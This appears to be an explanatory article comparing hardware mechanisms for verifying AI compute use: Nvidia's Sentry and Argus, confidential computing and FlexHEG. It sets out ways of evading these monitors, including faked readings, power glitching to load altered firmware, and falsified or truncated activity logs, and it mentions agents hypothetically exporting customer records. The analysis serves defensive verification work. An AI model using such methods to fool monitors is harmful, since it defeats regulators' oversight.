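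A large training run splits its work across thousands of chips, which have to exchange results continually. A card on the route between them could observe how many servers were working together and how much data they exchanged. In the design Petrie and Aarne call an "interlock", all data entering or leaving the AI chip must pass through a buffer that the guarantee processor can read, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the data the chip reports about its own work.

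Network cards can't monitor traffic on Nvidia's NVLink connections within a rack, because it bypasses them. This gap would matter much more for a rule about running agents than for the treaty in the example. One rack can run a great many agents, but a rack of 72 GPUs at the same speed would need about 44 years to perform 10²⁶ operations on its own, and more than four years if each GPU were ten times faster.

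An owner might also try to deceive the card. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker could fake the readings if the card's requests for GPU memory pass through several other components. They recommend comparing independent measurements, such as network traffic and power use, because the attacker would then have to falsify all of them consistently. The same reasoning applies to Sentry, which combines traffic and memory readings.

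Nvidia's confidential computing blocks other companies' devices from reading GPU memory directly, which is an obstacle for both Argus and Petrie and Aarne's design. Petrie and Aarne write that Nvidia may have to change this before a separate guarantee processor could work.

### Working products and unbuilt designs

Customers can use confidential computing today on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. Nvidia's *Release Notes* list AMD and Intel processors for its confidential containers, and every GPU in the server has to be in confidential mode. Multi-server support came late; when Petrie and Aarne wrote their report in April 2025, Nvidia's early version worked only within a single server.

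FlexHEG was still a design at that time. The only hardware Petrie and Aarne mention is a prototype that measured a chip's power use. They also describe work by two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, on signed records of how a developer trained a model. Those records rely on existing confidential computing and can show what a machine did, but its owner could still use another machine that keeps no records.

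The enclosure may be the hardest part. Manufacturers have sold tamper-responsive enclosures for decades, but these protect small chips that handle encryption keys. Petrie and Aarne found only four products on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for such devices. AI chips produce far more heat than these chips, and an enclosure has to let the heat out without giving an attacker a way in. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also suggests that adapting existing enclosures to AI chips may take substantial work.

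Simpler protection could come sooner if inspectors only need to detect tampering afterwards. They could use seals and cameras like those that monitor nuclear material. An owner might defeat one seal, but would find it much harder to defeat thousands without anyone noticing.

Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies plan to build this decade. They estimate that a chip maker would need one to four years to add the guarantee processor to its designs, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in leading AI work. Even if a manufacturer had started in April 2025 and everything had gone well, this would have taken until about the end of 2028. That is a strong argument for starting with network cards, which operators can replace without waiting for a new generation of AI chips.

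### Showing Sentry's records to a sceptical regulator

The three systems assume different opponents:

| System | Who may cheat | Whom the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry | The agent, or an intruder on the host | The operator and Nvidia |
| Confidential computing | The operator, its staff and other customers | The makers of the CPU and GPU |
| FlexHEG | The chips' owner, possibly a state that can take the hardware apart | The open design, and inspectors who check that factories followed it |

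Security depends heavily on who has physical access to the chip. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia did not claim in 2025 that its confidential computing could resist sophisticated physical tampering. An attacker with the right equipment can briefly disturb a chip's power supply as it checks a signature, making it accept altered firmware. A cloud provider would risk its business by doing this to a customer, but a government that wanted to break a treaty in secret might consider it well worth the effort.

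Suppose a regulator suspects that the company's agents have been copying customer records to another firm. The company denies it and hands over Sentry's activity log, in which every recorded export request was refused. The log's signatures are valid and its chain of fingerprints is unbroken. This would be good evidence if the regulator suspected only the agents, which had no access to the card. But the regulator suspects the company, which chose the card's software, wrote its rules and decided which servers would have a card.

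Attestation by the card would remove some of the regulator's doubts:

| What the company could have done | Would attestation expose it? |
|---|---|
| Installed an altered Sentry that leaves successful exports out of the log | Yes, because the fingerprint would not match Nvidia's version |
| Loosened the rules for one night and then restored them | Only if the card also attests to its rules and records every change |
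| Deleted the last entries in the log | No, unless the card had regularly sent its latest fingerprint to the regulator |
| Run the exporting agent on a server without a card | No |
| Extracted the card's signing key and written a false log | No, because the signatures would look genuine |

The regulator could make some of these checks without the company's help. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* (2023, last revised March 2026) covers attestation for its network devices, including BlueField-3. CoRIM is a standard format for publishing the fingerprints that a genuine device should report. Version 3.0 also describes a public web service for the certificates used to check the devices' signatures. The regulator could send a card a random number, as in the exchange for the model's key, and check the signed reply against Nvidia's published values.

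It is less clear how much of Sentry's log this would cover. The AI-generated summary of Nvidia's October post on Sentry mentions "attested telemetry", and the deployment guide for Argus calls its findings "attested insights". Neither explains exactly what the card signs or who could check it. A signed report on the card's software at startup would not help verify individual log entries unless the card tied the log-signing key to that report.

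For the server without a card, the regulator would need evidence from outside Sentry, such as purchase records, inspections or whistleblower reports. FlexHEG has a similar gap, which Petrie and colleagues propose to fill with a register of powerful chips and monitoring of the factories that make them.

The company might also have a legitimate reason to withhold the log, which could contain customers' names and the text of employees' prompts. With FlexHEG's approach to privacy, attested software on the card could read the full log and sign a single statement, for example that Sentry had allowed no export requests in November. The regulator would learn whether the rule had held on that server without seeing the log.
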